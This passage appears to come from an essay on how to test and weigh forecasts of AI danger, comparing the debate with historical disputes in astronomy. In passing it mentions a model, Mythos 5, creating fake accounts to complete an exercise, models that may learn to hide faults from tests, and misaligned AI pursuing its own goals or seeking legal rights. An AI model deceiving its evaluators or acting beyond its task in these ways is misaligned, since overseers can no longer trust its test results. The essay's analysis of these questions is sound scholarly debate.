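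LeCun still argued that language models lack an adequate understanding of the physical world and would need a different design to reach human-level intelligence. He may be right, because answering a question about a table requires much less than controlling a robot. But a sceptic who replaces each failed example with a harder one is making the same kind of repair as a pessimist who postpones the predicted danger to the next generation of models. The new example is useful if the sceptic specifies a task and a date, rather than just saying that models lack "real understanding".

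*Matthew Barnett's shortform* predicts that misaligned AI systems with goals of their own will campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because they would gain more from existing institutions than from overthrowing them. This prediction differs clearly from the forecast of a violent takeover, but no system has yet had enough independence to test it. Mythos 5's fake accounts are weak evidence against it, since the model was trying to finish an assigned exercise. A supporter of the human-drives theory could point out that human hackers also use fake accounts, but nobody had used the theory to predict the attack.

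In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and expected its effects to take decades to spread. Both essays treat adoption as the main limit on AI's effects, so rapid progress in models' abilities does not by itself refute either.

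Their position has consequences that others can check. The three authors describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. People who expect automated research to speed up progress everywhere should expect that gap to close. A fair test would require both sides to agree on which open-ended tasks to use, who will grade them, and how far the gap must move by a given year. Otherwise, each side could claim that almost any mix of successes and failures confirmed its view.

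### Where the comparison with astronomy fails

Astronomers who disagreed about Mercury shared Newton's theory and could calculate what it implied, but the arguments about AI have no common core. Yudkowsky expects AI to have preferences that nobody could predict, Cotra feared that models would pursue reward, and Christiano thought in 2016 that ordinary methods would be dangerous without any surprising discovery. A failed prediction by one of them may not count against the others, and a critic who treats them all as a single degenerating programme will blame people for claims they never made. A supporter can likewise give the whole field credit for a success that only one version of the argument predicted.

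The predictions are also much less precise than the astronomers' were. Le Verrier told Galle where to point a telescope, and Hall's exponent implied a particular motion of the Moon. The prediction that models will sometimes pursue the wrong goal is not quantitative, and a single incident is enough to confirm it. The most precise claims in this dispute concern the effects of training, such as the size of a grader gap. Getting from those claims to human extinction requires several further assumptions, and no experiment on present models tests all of those assumptions.

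AI models also change because people study them, whereas Mercury's orbit was unaffected by what astronomers published. When a test reveals a fault, developers train the next model to avoid it, so the fault may disappear. That would be a success for the developers, and it wouldn't show that the people who warned about the fault were wrong. But training may only have taught the model to hide the fault from that test, and developers can't tell from the test alone whether the fault is gone or hidden.

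The most serious difference is that the decisive test may come too late to act on. Yudkowsky and Soares think that safety methods can be tested only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, and must then work the first time on a system that could. On this view, no number of good results from weaker systems would be enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of system. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot take over the world either, and they expect people to find and correct mistakes while systems are at intermediate levels.

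Researchers can partly test that disagreement before any system is dangerous. The case for gradual correction becomes stronger if safety methods developed on one generation of models usually keep working on the next, larger one, and weaker if they often fail without warning as abilities increase. Neither result could prove what will happen at levels of ability that no model has reached.

Governments and companies therefore have to decide what to do before the dispute is settled. Dismissing a true warning could be far worse than accepting a false one, which is a reason to take precautions even if the probability of harm is fairly low. Precautions have drawbacks too, such as delays to useful medicines, and if the size of the imagined loss were enough to justify them, almost any frightening story would do so. The probability still has to be estimated from evidence, because high stakes do not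 make a revised argument more likely to be true.
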